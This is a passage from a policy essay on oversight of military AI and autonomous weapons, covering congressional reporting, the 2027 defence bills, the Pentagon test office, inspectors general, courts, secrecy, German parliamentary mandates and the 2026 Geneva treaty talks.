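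Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether the department complies. The annual reports go to the committees, so the public depends on members or officials to reveal whether a report arrived and how frank it was. The 2026 act created a similar problem by ordering senior officials to form a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April without requiring the department to announce it. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign of whether the committee existed.

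The same act orders the department to assess its major AI systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, against a common framework by January 2028. An office assistant with 10,000 users would need an assessment, but a model that 40 specialists use to attack networks might not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

### What the 2027 defence bills would add

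The Senate's draft defence policy bill for 2027 would fill part of this gap by creating a central repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Arms Control Today. The House version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Under either bill, reports would be prompted by a system's behaviour rather than an official's decision. Someone would still have to recognise the behaviour as odd and report it, and Congress would benefit only if its members or auditors could read the entries.

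The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants to put the review process for autonomous weapons into law. The process is currently set by a directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite without Congress. The Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The text does not mention waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still grant them.

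The House version gives the department a year to update its policy, which would need to include procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The House version is much less detailed than the Senate's, but a detailed law can become outdated while Congress is busy with other matters. Basumallik and colleagues propose that any strict rules expire after a year or two, which would force members to review them.

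Neither version was law at the start of December. The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July, a week after the Senate failed to open debate on its version. Senate Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026) reports that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain and reports that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

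Legislators can also question officials in public. At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst noted that the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, and asked whether the rules were keeping up. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". He cited the enemy threat and the lessons of the Iran war, so his answer does not show whether he wanted stricter or looser rules.

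Congress's strongest tool is its control of funding, because members can refuse to fund a weapon before it exists. They more often use funding to make officials answer to them. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes how the Senate bill restricts officials' travel until they meet set objectives. One clause in *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) limits travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. This limit may get a late report delivered, but it will not take a faulty drone out of service.

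Congress could instead question the suppliers, who may know more about a model than the Pentagon does, but getting answers from them may now take longer. President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on handling them, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

### The independent test office

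Legislators cannot test weapons themselves, and members of Congress suspected that the services were testing too leniently the weapons they wanted to buy. In 1983 Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The services run most of the tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes, observes the tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

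A major programme cannot enter full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon works. But the department may go ahead after a bad report, and full-rate production can begin long after many units have been built. The F-35 fighter reached that point in March 2024, after years of delay in a simulator needed for its final tests. By then Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 of them. Software could be distributed even more widely before the director reports, since an unfinished program can go to thousands of users in a day.

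In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year and argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. This argument has some merit, because each service has its own test organisation and duplicate reports are wasteful. However, those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. With half the staff and the same number of programmes, each remaining evaluator has about twice as many to follow.

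The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports. The Senate draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated against enemies who adapt. That testing needs red teams, realistic ranges and people who understand machine learning. If Congress adds the duty without restoring the money, the office will probably just check other people's test reports, and will learn about unexpected behaviour only if the service noticed it first.

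### Inspectors, auditors and courts

An inspector general investigates a department from inside it, but the law protects their independence. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and take complaints from anyone in the armed forces. The hypothetical sergeant whose colonel ignored his warning about false alerts could have taken his figures to the inspector general.

A defense secretary can stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he judges this necessary for national security, although Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss the inspector general. In January 2025 Trump removed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were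 unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The Government Accountability Office is more independent of the Pentagon, since it works for Congress and its head serves a single 15-year term. Its survey of ten Pentagon AI projects found gaps in monitoring that officials might never have disclosed voluntarily. However, the auditors can only recommend changes. They usually examine how a programme is run, so they would be more likely to find a missing monitoring plan than an unknown ability in a model.

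American courts can give binding orders but rarely review the choice of a target. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the Clinton administration had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The factory's owners denied any such links and sued. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case because judges could not second-guess the president's decision to attack. If a bad software alert led to a strike on a family's lorry, the family's suit would probably fail for the same reason, and they would also face the immunities that protect the government and its suppliers.

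Judges are more willing to hear disputes about contracts and free speech. Anthropic's case was such a dispute, and it produced an unusually detailed public account of what a supplier can and cannot do to a model on military systems. That account was a useful by-product, but overseers cannot rely on disputes between companies and the Pentagon for the information they need.

### Secrecy on top of opacity

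Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, argues in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* that military AI is obscure in two ways. Classification hides what the armed forces do from nearly everyone outside them, and even the model's engineers find it hard to understand how the model works.

Military AI is harder to oversee when it is both secret and hard to explain than when it is only one of the two. If a committee with the right security clearances asks why a missile hit the wrong building, its staff can read the classified file and may find that a technician typed the wrong coordinates. But if the committee asks why a recognition program mistook a school bus for a missile launcher, the file may hold only the image, the program's answer and a confidence score. The officials don't know the reason either. The committee then needs experts who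 can run the program on similar images, and few legislators have such people on their staff.

Deeks proposes borrowing from the law on covert action, under which the president must approve each operation in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees before it starts. A similar law for high-risk military AI would notify Congress earlier than section 1061 does. It would work best for a few very dangerous systems, since no president can carefully consider every update. It would not make the model any easier to understand, and the document the president signed would omit any ability that nobody knew about.

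The case for some secrecy is strong. An enemy who learns the details of a fault could exploit it until engineers fix it, and staff may write more frankly about failures in a classified report than in one that journalists will read.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for facts that an enemy could not use. An enemy who knew how many weapons went through senior review last year, or how many waivers were in force, would learn almost nothing about how to defeat any of them. Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment. In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret electronics caught fire and crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers killed in the crash asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report without any judge reading it. One engineer's daughter obtained it in 2000 and found that it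 described poor maintenance but contained no technical secrets about the electronics. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case, partly because details of how the bomber worked might have been sensitive at the time.

In 1953, a judge or a cleared committee could have read the report in private. To review a recognition program, they would also need permission to test it.

### A parliament that votes first

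Since a constitutional court ruling in 1994, the German government has needed the consent of parliament, the Bundestag, to send armed troops on operations abroad. Each mandate normally sets the mission, the area, a maximum number of troops and an end date, usually within a year. The Bundestag's budget committee has also long had to approve individual defence contracts worth more than €25 million. Soldiers can complain directly to a parliamentary commissioner, who has access to the defence ministry's files.

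These powers delayed armed drones for years. In 2018 the Bundestag agreed to lease Israeli Heron TP drones without weapons. The Social Democrats, then part of the governing coalition, refused to arm them in December 2020 and asked for more debate. The committee approved the missiles in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Supporters of the drones argued that the delay had left German troops abroad without protection. It also let members debate the missiles before the drones could fire them, which Congress cannot be sure of doing when a weapon has received a waiver.

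The German system would help much less with repurposing. The €25 million threshold is based on price, so it would not catch a change like the imagined navy's, which connected ship-recognition software to a missile battery at almost no cost. A mandate limits where troops go and for how long, but contains little about which programs they use there. The governing parties also usually have a majority, and the Bundestag has never refused a government's request to deploy troops. Still, a mandate that expires every year gives members a regular occasion to ask what a system has done since the last vote.

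### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva talks

A national parliament can restrain only its own forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has asked governments since 2021 for a treaty that deals directly with unpredictable behaviour. The treaty would have three parts:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
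- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people;
- limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering their targets, the area and duration of their use, and the need for people to supervise them and switch them off.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would clearly cover one that rewrote its own rules for choosing targets during a battle. It is less useful when software that no longer changes behaves unexpectedly. The designers of the imagined tank-hunting aircraft believed they could predict its behaviour, and would have sincerely said so until it began to follow fuel lorries. The limits on area and duration would probably protect more people in that case, because an aircraft allowed to search only an empty valley for an hour can do less damage, whatever it has learned.

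Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do next. An expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible text but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

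Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block it. According to the Greek site InfoCom, diplomats told Reuters that Russian objections over procedure had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled.

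The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to write an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said states will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture of both (Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

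American officials make two main arguments against a ban: that automation can make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, and that the United States may need these weapons if its rivals build them. The first argument is plausible for some weapons, but it depends on test results that the public has not seen. It also does not count against banning weapons with unpredictable effects, because nobody can promise that those will spare civilians. The second argument is harder to answer, because a state that gave up a useful weapon would have to trust its enemies to do the same. Yet Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones against a far larger neighbour, was among the states that supported or were ready to accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

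Trust matters because nobody has a good way to verify compliance. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the difference between a gun that waits for a person and one that fires by itself may be a setting that its crew can change in seconds. To judge whether a weapon was predictable, inspectors would need its software, its test records and details of where its owner planned to use it. Few governments would hand these over. After a suspicious attack, investigators could examine a captured drone or ask for its logs, but this would catch only some violations, and only after the attack.

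A treaty can still do some good without inspectors. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, and the ban has largely held. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, because they had other ways to disable an enemy, and they expect far more from autonomous weapons.

InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers think supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should prepare to leave the consensus system. Canada and other states did this with landmines in 1997, when they wrote a treaty that most of the world later joined. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard that embarrasses states outside it. It would bind members that buy or host such weapons but not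 the countries most likely to build them, and members might leave when they felt threatened.

### Summits and a channel for incidents

Governments that reject a treaty sometimes accept a political commitment instead. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. They agreed, among other things, that people should be able to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour, and that systems which keep learning need monitoring so that their safety features don't degrade. These are sensible measures against unanticipated capabilities, but the declaration is not binding and nobody inspects the states that endorsed it.

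Support had weakened by February 2026, when Spain hosted a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, which included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while rivals move ahead. The principles also asked states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. Other governments could read that information and ask about it, but they could not check whether troops followed the rules.

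The United States and China have since taken a narrower step. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Both governments can support this more easily than a ban because neither has to give up a weapon. The channel could be valuable if a software fault sent an American drone into Chinese airspace and Chinese officers had ten minutes to decide whether it was an attack.

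The channel will help only if somebody answers and the other side believes the explanation. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. To make a claim of lost control easier to believe, the two sides could agree beforehand to share evidence that reveals little sensitive information, such as the drone's authorised flight area and recorded track. The American crew would also have to notice the fault before Chinese radar operators did, or Washington would have no explanation to offer when the call came.
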